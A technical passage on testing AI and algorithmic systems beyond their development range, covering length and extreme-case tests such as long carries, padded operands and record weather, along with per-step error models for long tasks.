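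If developers compute a separate 95% bound at each of 12 rungs, the chance that all 12 hold can be as low as 54%. To be 95% confident in all 12 at once, they can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/12, which raises the bound for 25 clean trials from 11.3% to 19.7%.

The opposite mistake is to assume the worst at every rung at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities taken from the rule of three gives a more pessimistic result than the stated 5% level implies. If the adder passes all 300 sums across 12 rungs, its average failure rate over those rungs is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence, although the average of the 12 separate bounds is 11.3%. But the average could still be 1.0% if the adder failed about one sum in nine on a single rung.

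### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a good example of testing two kinds of novelty separately. They trained small language models from scratch to find shortest routes, so they knew the whole development range. They then tested the models on new maps and on longer routes.

Each map is a grid of junctions with some of the connections blocked. In the first stage of training, the model learned from 10 million random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. After this stage, its routes always followed real connections but were never the shortest. In the second stage, it learned from shortest routes of up to 20 steps on a single map of 50 by 40 junctions. Given a start and an end, it had to write the route as a list of compass directions, without writing out any intermediate steps. The researchers accepted any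 shortest route.

For the first kind of novelty, they used three other maps, of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 junctions, and kept the routes within 20 steps. The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time. For the second kind, they tested longer routes, using 3,000 new pairs of start and end points for each range of lengths. Success fell to 77% for routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53% for routes of 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map as on the new ones, so unfamiliar maps did not cause it.

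A model might fail on a longer route simply because the route is more likely to include a difficult stretch. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, both within the length the model was trained on, and gave the model each part as a separate problem.

| Success rate (%) | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Both parts, as separate problems | 84.6 | 79.6 |
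| Whole route, among cases where it solved both parts | 81.1 | 58.9 |

Difficult stretches do not fully explain the failures. If they did, the figures in the last row would be close to 100%, but the model failed on 41% of the longest routes even though it could solve both parts. Tong and colleagues call this *recursive instability*, meaning that the model cannot reliably keep applying its learned rule over a longer route.

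They also tested other explanations for the decline. Counting any valid route to the destination as a success raised the scores, but the decline remained, so strict scoring was not the cause. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest result also raised the scores without removing the decline. Text length is also an unlikely cause, because the random walks averaged about 130 tokens, far more than a 40-step route needs.

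The model may have coped with new maps but not with longer routes because of how it tracks distance. Tong and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal state. The network sorted distances of 1 to 20 steps into ten bands, and it chose the right band up to 86% of the time on a map it had not trained on. The model therefore seems to track distance in a form that works on any map it knows. Distances on a new map still lie between 1 and 20 steps, whereas on a longer route the model starts further from its destination than it ever did while learning shortest routes. This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers examined only distances within the trained range.

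The success on new maps is also narrower than it sounds. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* compares this kind of transfer to a person who learns to walk shortest paths in New York and can then navigate Paris from a map. But Tong and colleagues' model had already been trained on random walks across the new maps. The maps were new to its training on shortest paths, but their layout was within its development range.

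Success at 30 steps rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 and 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 steps made performance worse. A model trained on routes of up to 34 steps is no longer extrapolating at 30, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would do at 50. These models were small and had to answer without writing out their working, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what large current systems can do.

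### Two difficulty controls in one benchmark

Yang and colleagues' *ACE-Bench*, also called AgentCE-Bench, varies two parameters in a grid, the number of hidden slots and the number of decoys. Hidden slots are the gaps the model has to fill in a schedule of 35 entries. A decoy is a candidate that meets the rules for its own slot but breaks a rule for the whole schedule, such as a limit on total cost.

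The researchers first varied each parameter alone. With no decoys, the number of steps the models took grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden slots. With 15 hidden slots, adding decoys lowered the scores of all three models in the trial.

They then combined six counts of hidden slots, from 1 to 21, with nine counts of decoys, from 0 to 25. They created one case for each of the 54 combinations in each of six settings, such as course timetables and travel itineraries, making 324 cases. Average scores for the 13 models ranged from 0.6% to 84.9%. The weakest model scored near zero almost everywhere on the grid, while stronger models got worse as the number of slots or decoys increased. A single average doesn't show this pattern, and neither would a single "largest size" for each model, because the number of slots a model can fill depends on the number of decoys.

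The grid shows trends across whole rows and columns more reliably than it shows results for any single combination. The trends rest on 36 to 54 cases per value, while each combination has only six cases per model. Even if a model passes all six, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 39%.

The two parameters are also less independent than they look. The number of decoys is a total for the whole schedule, so 21 decoys all fall in one slot when there is a single gap but can spread over many slots when there are 21 gaps. Each slot has 25 candidates, one of which is correct, so a single gap has room for at most 24 decoys. The combination of one gap with 25 decoys therefore cannot exist exactly as the paper describes it.

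### Comparisons that help explain a result

Running a second system on the same ladder helps show whether a failure comes from the system or from the test. If a plain program that does school addition passes at 320 digits under the same limits, the cases are solvable and the scoring works at that size. If both systems first fail at the same rung, the test itself may be at fault. *ForagerSim* (2026) compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional map-building program and a human on the same eight scenarios, which involved exploring simulated worlds. The program and the human did comparatively well, which suggests that the scenarios were feasible and that the trained agents were weak at reasoning with maps.

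Testing a claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, requires several *training seeds*. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values, and networks trained with different seeds can perform alike inside the development range but differently beyond it. *HorizonFlow* (2026), which studies agents that plan routes through mazes, used three seeds and 125 test problems for each. The 375 trials therefore come from only three independent training runs. Even if the networks from all three seeds passed a test, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds that would fail it would be 63%.

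*HorizonFlow* also shows how to isolate the effect of one component. It compares two versions of a system that differ only in how they set the length of the planned route. Because both versions share the same training data, training budget and other parts, any consistent difference in success must come from that component.

Changing one parameter at a time gives equally clear comparisons for test cases and training data, but the result can depend on the values of the other parameters. Tong and colleagues varied two properties of their training routes while keeping the total amount of data about the same. They raised the share of the map's junctions that appeared in training from 4% to 80% in even steps, and the number of destinations for each starting point from 1 to 128 by doubling. Going from 1 destination to 128 raised success on new maps from 8% to 29% with 4% of the junctions, and from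 47% to 91% with 32% of the junctions. A researcher who tried only the 4% setting would have underestimated how much extra destinations can help. If testers can't run every combination, they should vary each parameter from at least two different baseline settings.

### When developers know the ladder

If testers publish the series of sizes in advance, developers can design for those sizes. A developer who knows that the largest cases have 320 digits can make the answer field 321 characters wide and pass. The published sizes are then part of the range the system was developed on. Teney and colleagues' study of VQA-CP showed how much developers can gain once a test guides their choices.

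Fresh cases solve only part of this problem. Dsouza and colleagues generate problems from templates with adjustable parameters and compute the answers, so testers can produce a new set whenever they need one. Memorising old problems therefore doesn't help a system, but a new set of 320-digit sums doesn't show how it handles 321-digit sums.

Testers have to fix the plan in advance, but they don't have to make all of it public. They can announce that they will use eight sizes between 21 and 5,000 digits, and keep the sizes secret until the developers hand over a finished adder. To prove that they didn't pick the sizes afterwards, they can add a long random string to the list and publish a cryptographic hash of the result beforehand. The hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the list but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed.

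Keeping the test sizes secret makes it pointless to patch a system for a few specific sizes, but a developer can still build an adder with a fixed width of 5,000 digits. That adder would be useful, and its development range would extend to 5,000 digits. Testing it beyond that range would require longer sums, which are easy to generate.

Some testers might prefer to choose sizes based on how the system performs. Dsouza and colleagues' method does something similar. A language model repeatedly adjusts a task's parameters until the system under test gets close to a chosen score, such as 50%. This keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy, and the settings it finds help show where the system struggles, but the score itself is uninformative because the search picked those settings to produce it.

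## Unequal and extreme cases that reveal uneven behaviour

Testing an adder on longer and longer sums varies only their length. If every test sum has two equally long numbers with random digits, an adder can pass them all, up to 320 digits, and still get 555,555,555,555 + 444,444,444,445 wrong. These numbers have only 12 digits, but the last column produces a carry that runs through all the others. Such an adder shows *non-uniform behaviour*, which means that its results can differ greatly between sums with the same size parameter, here the number of digits.

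Testers can look for this with an *asymmetric extreme case*, a test in which one parameter or feature is extreme and the others are ordinary. In the sum above, the numbers have an ordinary length but the carry is as long as possible. A test that is merely larger, such as one with two random 100-digit numbers instead of 20-digit ones, leaves everything else typical.

An *adversarial example* is made by searching for a small change to an input that makes the system fail. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) defines such a test by the largest change the attacker may make. The search usually depends on the system under attack, so an adversarial example that makes one adder fail may not make another fail. An asymmetric extreme case comes from the task, so testers can write it down before they have seen any system and give the same case to every system they compare.

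### Length, magnitude and structure

Hashemi and colleagues, who study neural networks that imitate classical algorithms, distinguish two other ways a test can leave the training distribution. In a length test, the inputs contain more numbers than in training, but the numbers come from the same range. In a value, or magnitude, test, the inputs contain as many numbers as in training, but some are larger than any the network was trained on.

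A test can also change the structure of the input while keeping its length and values familiar. For a program that sorts numbers, one such input is a list that is already in order. One simple version of quicksort, which splits a list around its first entry, needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a shuffled list of a million entries, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order.

In written arithmetic, length usually increases with magnitude because larger numbers have more digits. Adding leading zeros increases a number's length without changing its value. For example, 000002 has as many digits as 739,154, but its value is only 2.

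Success at one kind of extreme is weak evidence of success at others. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the developers of the weather model Pangu-Weather supported their claim about extreme weather with two typhoons that were extreme mainly in strength. On typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather did better overall than models built on physical equations, but worse on the rare storms that suddenly change direction.

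### A network that added 2,000-bit numbers

The best example of non-uniform behaviour in arithmetic involves a small network for tasks such as binary addition and multiplication. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the network, which stores the problem in a grid of cells, with one row for each symbol. It uses the same rule to update every cell from the cells next to it, and repeats this update once for each symbol. The rule has about 30,000 parameters however long the problem is, so the network can run on inputs of any length.

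Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits), with 10,000 examples for each length. They counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. The best networks made no errors in addition or multiplication at any length tested, up to 2,000 bits. Technical limits kept the researchers from testing much longer numbers. A more conventional network with about 200,000 parameters got 73% of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100.

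The researchers trained 729 versions of the network for each result, with different settings and random seeds. Many versions worked up to 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked at 2,000. If the researchers used the 2,000-bit scores to choose which versions to report, as seems likely, then 2,000 bits is part of the development range for those versions.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes larger Neural GPUs that could also handle decimal numbers. The adders got more than 99% of random sums right on numbers far longer than those in training, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as an error. But most of the decimal adders became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than about six digits, and the binary adders typically failed when it had to travel more than about 20 bits.

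### Why random sums rarely contain long carries

When two random binary numbers are added, each column is equally likely to contain 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. Two 1s start a carry, and two 0s stop any carry that arrives from the right. A 0 and a 1 pass it on, because together with the carry they make 2, which leaves a 0 in the column and carries a 1. A carry therefore passes through each column with probability 1/2, and through *k* columns in a row with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>.

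In decimal addition, a column passes a carry on only if its two digits add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs do, so the probability that a carry passes through *k* columns is 10<sup>−k</sup>.

A long sum has many columns where a carry could start. If the numbers have *n* digits, the expected number of carries that pass through at least *k* columns is

$$(n-k)\,s\,q^{k},$$

where *s* is the chance that a column starts a carry and *q* is the chance that a column passes one on. In binary, *s* is 1/4 and *q* is 1/2. In decimal, *s* is 45/100 and *q* is 1/10.

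| Random sums of two numbers with | Columns the carry passes through | Share of sums with such a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decimal digits | 4 or more | 1 in 230 |
| 100 decimal digits | 6 or more | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100 decimal digits | 9 or more | 1 in 24 million |
| 100 bits | 20 or more | 1 in 52,000 |
| 2,000 bits | 20 or more | 1 in 2,100 |
| 2,000 bits | 40 or more | 1 in 2.2 billion |

An adder that fails whenever a carry passes through four or more columns would still get about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right. This meets the 99% standard that Price and colleagues used to decide whether a network had generalised.

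Making random sums longer does little to test long carries. Doubling the length of two binary numbers roughly doubles the number of places where a carry can start, but each extra column halves the chance that a carry gets that far. The longest carry therefore grows by only about one column. It typically passes through about five columns in a 100-bit sum and about nine in a 2,000-bit sum. Kaiser and Sutskever's perfect score at 2,000 bits is compatible with the weakness that Price and colleagues found a year later, because a test of several hundred such sums would probably contain no carry through more than 20 columns.

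Price and colleagues included sums with long carries in the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. The resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30. The extra examples helped the networks handle longer carries, but the networks did not learn a rule that works for carries of any length.

A fault seen once in 24 million random sums can still matter, because the numbers people add often aren't random. A mileage counter that goes from 099,999 to 100,000 carries through almost every digit. Computers usually store −1 as a row of 1s, so adding 1 to it sends a carry through the whole number. The calculation above gives the chance of a long carry for one particular distribution of numbers, and the numbers people add in practice may have a very different one.

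### Two times two with zeros in front

One of Price and colleagues' networks made errors on less than 1% of products of random 100-digit numbers, and it also got 2 × 2 right. But when they wrote each 2 with 99 zeros in front of it, the answer had a block of stray digits in the middle and ended in 14 instead of 4. The network got 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right in the same padded form.

There are only 100 pairs of single-digit numbers, so one can test them all. When each number was padded with 99 leading zeros, one trained network multiplied 38 of the pairs incorrectly. A random test would almost certainly have missed these cases, since the chance that two random strings of 100 digits both begin with 99 zeros is 10<sup>−198</sup>. The networks also failed much more often when the product was 10<sup>100</sup> or one less.

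Price and colleagues describe these failures as reminiscent of adversarial examples, but their test cases didn't come from a search for small changes. A tester who knew how people write and multiply numbers could have listed padded digits, long carries and products close to a power of ten without seeing the network.

Networks trained with different seeds failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks can remove those errors. But all the networks failed consistently on products that require long carries.

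In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) propose a method for choosing networks that will work outside their training range. They train several networks independently, use a verification program to find the largest disagreement between each pair over a whole region of inputs, and repeatedly discard the networks that disagree most with the rest. They assume that correct answers are alike, while wrong answers can differ in many ways. They report that the method ranked networks well on tasks that included simple arithmetic. It would probably catch the padded products, because the networks' errors there vary. But networks that share a weakness can give similar wrong answers, so agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error.

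### 1,121 versions of the same adder

Price and colleagues trained the same decimal adder 1,121 times, each with a different seed, and found the carry length at which each one's error rate passed 50%. This limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the adders and at least 33 for nearly all the others, about 5.5%. About 1% reached 52 or more, and the best reached 112.

Random 100-digit sums would hardly reveal differences in how far these adders can carry, because only about one sum in 240,000 has a carry through seven or more columns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

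Anyone who trains only a few networks can easily misjudge the method. If 5.5% of seeds give an adder with a limit of 33 or more, someone who trains three adders has an 84% chance of getting none that good. They might conclude that this kind of network can't carry more than nine digits, although the same training sometimes produces one that can carry 112.

Training more seeds and keeping the best gives a better adder, but even the best one here has a limit. The share of adders that reach a given carry length seemed to fall roughly as a power of the length, and Price and colleagues estimated that finding one that reaches 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. This estimate is very rough because it extends the trend to about nine times the longest carry any adder managed. A power law through two of the published points (5% at 33 and 1% at 52) gives about 3.5 million attempts instead,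 which is still impractical.

### A grid of operand lengths

The numbers being added or multiplied are called *operands*. If testers always use operands of equal length, they can miss faults that appear only when one is short and the other is long.

Suppose an AI agent writes a multiplication program. The product of an *a*-digit number and a *b*-digit number has at most *a* + *b* digits, but the program reserves 2*a* digits for the answer. This is enough if the first number is at least as long as the second. If the second is much longer, the program runs out of room and cuts off part of the answer.

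A tester runs 1,000 multiplications, most of them with operands of equal length:

| First number | Second number | Tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (10 digits) | Short (10 digits) | 480 | 480 |
| Long (100 digits) | Long (100 digits) | 480 | 480 |
| Long (100 digits) | Short (10 digits) | 20 | 20 |
| Short (10 digits) | Long (100 digits) | 20 | 0 |

The overall score is 98%, even though the program fails every time a short number comes first and a long one second. With the same number of tests in each row, the score would be 75%. If the tester chose both lengths independently from 1 to 100, nearly half the tests would fail. The score depends on the mix of tests as much as on the program, so the tester should report each row separately.

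Testing only with numbers of equal length, however long, would never find this fault. The program passes at 100 × 100 digits and would also pass at a million × a million. It fails on much smaller products, so describing it as "correct up to 100 digits" would be misleading.

Accuracy can also depend on the order of the operands, so the grid needs both short × long and long × short. The tester can check for this without a reference solver by swapping the two numbers and comparing the answers, which should match. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they match.

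Kaiser and Sutskever tested their network, the Neural GPU, only on the equal-length part of such a grid. They always gave it numbers of equal length but allowed leading zeros, so a shorter number could be padded to match a longer one. In principle, this includes unequal pairs. But a random 2,000-bit number has only a 2<sup>−100</sup> chance of beginning with at least 100 zeros, so the operands in a random test nearly always have almost the same true length.

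The format of an unequal pair can also change the result. Price and colleagues trained small networks on three formats: unpadded (12345+67), padded with zeros in front of the shorter number (12345+00067), and aligned, which also pads the shorter number but puts one number above the other. Addition worked best in the aligned format and worst in the unpadded one, but alignment made multiplication harder. A grid in one format therefore may not predict how a network does in another, so testers should use the format that people will type.

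### Storms stronger than any in training

Extreme cases occur naturally in weather. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

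The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere in steps of a few hours. From its training data, which cover 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels of the usual five-level scale. For comparison, they made a second data set of the same size by removing other samples at random and keeping all the strong storms. They trained five networks on each data set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

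The networks trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The networks trained without them were about as good at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms, but they couldn't forecast how strong those storms would become. The pressure they forecast fell quickly until it neared 988 hPa, then much more slowly, and barely went below 980 hPa.

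When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken, but the real storm grew stronger. The networks err towards the range of storm strengths they were trained on. This is dangerous because the forecast shows a plausible, moderate hurricane, with no sign that anything is wrong.

The training data for these networks included pressures below 988 hPa, but only from storms outside the tropics, which often reach such pressures. Those storms get their energy in a different way from tropical cyclones and have a different pattern of winds. The tropical cyclones in the training data all had higher pressures. A test that checked one variable at a time would have placed tropical cyclones below 988 hPa inside the training range.

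The networks did better when similar storms remained in the data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the networks forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms in the missing region. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the network trained on all the data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, refers in its title to this kind of transfer between regions.

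Sun and colleagues tested only one model, and their result doesn't mean that AI models forecast strong storms badly when their training data includes such storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts with lead times at least a day shorter. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other models on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

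### Record heat and record cold

A model may go wrong on extreme heat but not on extreme cold, or the reverse. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on both, and on extreme wind. They divided the world's land into small cells and found each cell's highest and lowest temperature and highest wind speed for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. In 2020, these records were broken in about 163,000 cases for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. Neighbouring cells often break records in the same weather event, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

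The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi generally matched or beat HRES, a leading physics-based model, on ordinary days. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The AI forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, so in both cases they erred towards the training range. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft limit near its old extreme. HRES had a much smaller bias.

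Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Some of the records may not have been new to GraphCast, because the version that made the 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019. The way they scored the models raises a more serious objection.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, point out that a test limited to days when a record fell ignores false alarms. A model that forecasts records too often gains on such a test and loses nothing. (Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study, is one of the authors.) They compared HRES with three AI models on forecasts for 2022, one to ten days ahead:

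| Model | Heat records missed (%) | Cold records missed (%) | Heat records forecast for every 100 observed | Cold records forecast for every 100 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 49 | 152 | 95 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 94 | 37 | 10 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 70 | 60 | 48 |
| Aurora | 73 | 65 | 38 | 45 |

All three AI models forecast too few heat records and too few cold records. Pangu-Weather missed a larger share of the cold records, Aurora missed a larger share of the heat records, and GraphCast missed equal shares of both. Pangu-Weather's miss rate was slightly higher than Aurora's for heat but about 30 percentage points higher for cold, so testing only heat would understate the difference between them.

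HRES missed the fewest records, but about 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms, against 29% for Aurora. On a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how well the size of their forecasts matched reality. The earlier *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected for such mismatches and found AI models the most informative in most settings.

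*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why the forecasts lean towards the middle. Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a place has a record of 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C. The best forecast by this measure is 38°C, which is 4 degrees too cool if the record is broken. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so Wessel and colleagues consider it unfair to compare such models with it.

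This explains why a good model can fall short of records even if it extrapolates well, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES has a smaller bias. A simulation that picked 34°C or 42°C at random, with equal odds, would also be 4 degrees too cool on average on days when the record was broken. HRES forecasts too many heat records, which probably accounts for part of its advantage on heat. It doesn't forecast too many cold records, so an extrapolation problem in the AI models remains a plausible explanation for its advantage on cold.

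Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together show the range of likely outcomes. In 2022, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, depending on lead time. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen, two newer AI models. Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble had predicted, while the AI models predicted them at close to the right rate.

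These results count against any general claim that AI models can't forecast record heat. But Wessel and colleagues say they don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they tested only the hot tail in a single year.

Their study also shows how hard it can be to find the right answer at an extreme. Two standard datasets describing the same weather in 2022 contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models clearly outperformed the physics-based model when measured against one dataset, but the results were mixed against the other. The AI models also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. There, 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every forecast in an AI model's ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Testers can compute the right answer for an adder exactly, but when the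 reference is itself an estimate, they should check the extremes against a second reference.

### A checklist for choosing cases

Testers should choose unequal and extreme cases based on what they know about the task and how people will use the system, and report each kind separately from the random cases.

- **Both tails.** Test the smallest values as well as the largest. For an adder, this includes 0, single digits and numbers with zeros in front. For a forecast of temperature, it includes record cold as well as record heat, with a separate score for each.
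- **Unequal pairs.** Combine a very short operand with a very long one, in both orders. If a task has three or more parameters, make each one extreme in turn while the others stay ordinary, and then try extreme values of two at once.
- **Odd and even values.** Include sizes on either side of each round number, such as 63, 64 and 65, because some methods work only for odd sizes.
- **Repeated or symmetric structure.** Try numbers made of a single repeated digit, two identical operands, a number and its reverse, and answers that are exactly a power of ten or one less. For lists, try entries that are all equal or already in order.
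- **Rare internal events.** List the steps that a correct method sometimes has to take, such as carrying, borrowing or backtracking, and work out how often random cases require a long run of them. If the answer is one in a million, build such cases by hand, and make the runs longer than any that the development cases could have contained.

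## How accuracy falls as the size grows

Developers can test a system at a series of sizes and plot its accuracy against size. Accuracy may decline slowly, drop suddenly, or fall at one size and recover at the next. The shape of the curve alone does not show whether the system's method has stopped working or the system is making occasional slips. A constant rate of slips can look like a sudden drop, and very different faults can produce the same slow decline.

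### A constant error rate can look like a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and *N* disks of different sizes. The disks start on one peg, stacked from largest at the bottom to smallest on top. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple made the puzzle a well-known test of reasoning models, as the next section describes.

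Before the largest disk can move, the other *N* − 1 disks must all be on the spare peg. The player then moves the largest disk and puts the others on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, *M*(*N*) = 2<sup>N</sup> − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

The *per-step error rate*, ε, is the chance that one elementary step in a long task goes wrong, which here means one move. The simplest model of a long task makes three assumptions: ε is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and a single error spoils the result. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses this model to estimate how the cost of long tasks grows. For the puzzle, it gives

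$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-\varepsilon)^{2^N-1}.$$

Suppose a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Suppose a Tower of Hanoi solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks. Its chance of finishing without an error halves every 693 moves, so accuracy plotted against moves falls in a smooth curve. Plotted against disks, the same results drop sharply around ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Testers should therefore plot accuracy against the number of steps as well as the size parameter. For school addition, the two plots look alike, because each extra digit adds one column of work.

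The choice of scale also affects how large an improvement seems. In this model, a solver with error rate ε per move has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε moves. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 moves to 693 but adds only about three disks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

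### When errors depend on earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues also gave language models a correct plan for a long synthetic task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when there were many steps. A model's mistakes stay in the text it works from, and the researchers attribute much of the decline in accuracy to the model reading them. If earlier mistakes do make further ones more likely, as the researchers suggest, errors at different steps are not independent.

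Dependence of this kind does not necessarily make perfect runs rarer. Suppose 1% of moves are wrong. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-move runs are perfect. If they come in bursts of ten, a burst starts about once in 1,000 moves, and about 90% of runs are perfect. The first error spoils a run, so later errors make no difference. Perfect runs become rarer than the simple model predicts only if the risk of a *first* error rises as the run goes on.

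*Beyond pass@1* (2026) examined 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four bands of length. Average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. The paper finds a steeper decline than independent errors would produce, and attributes it to errors that persist once an agent has made them. But where a run must be perfect to succeed, persistence alone would make the decline shallower. The levelling off between long and very long tasks also suggests that the bands differ in more than length, since a longer task of the same kind shouldn't be easier.

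*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the risk of error rises as a run goes on. But it also found that agents rarely recover from an error, so later steps are often wrong because of an earlier one, and average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a formula in which the error rate grows steadily with each step, and estimates that growth from the overall accuracy curve. The paper acknowledges that this estimate matches the error rate in runs that are correct so far only under an assumption it doesn't verify.

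Testers can directly measure the risk of an error at a given step by counting errors at that step only in runs that were correct until then. They can also start the system from a correct position halfway through the task and see whether it does better than when it gets there by itself.

A flat accuracy curve can also mislead. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), accuracy fell by about 43% on average from 5-step to 95-step procedures. Accuracy hardly fell for two small models, but only because they already got very few of the short procedures right.

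### Raju and Netrapalli's model of accumulated noise

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes errors to noise that builds up over the length of a task, rather than to independent slips. Raju and Netrapalli study repetitive tasks with exact answers, such as arithmetic. Each step depends on only a few of the tokens in front of the model. For addition, these are one digit from each number and a carry. A language model weighs earlier tokens through *attention* when it produces the next one, and Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens.

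They measure the size of a task by a number *c*, such as the number of digits in each operand, and make four assumptions:

- For a given task and prompt, the language model behaves like a small network whose internal numbers differ slightly from those of a perfect solver. The same small network has to serve for every size.
- The difference between the two networks' internal results is an *error vector*. The model writes a wrong token when the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ.
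- The largest error vector in an answer has *q* components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. The number *q* counts the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.
- The variance grows with the size of the task as σ²*c*<sup>2α</sup>. If the small errors from different tokens are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is 1/2. If they all push the same way, α is 1.

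An answer is correct if its largest error vector stays below the threshold. Under these assumptions, the accuracy *a* is the probability that the squares of *q* normal variables add up to less than τ²:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad \gamma(s,y)=\int_0^y t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

Γ(*s*) is the same integral taken to infinity, and *r* = *q*σ²/τ² is a noise rate. The product *rc*<sup>2α</sup> is the average squared length of the largest error vector divided by the squared threshold. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which leaves two parameters to fit, *r* and *q*.

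With *q* = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

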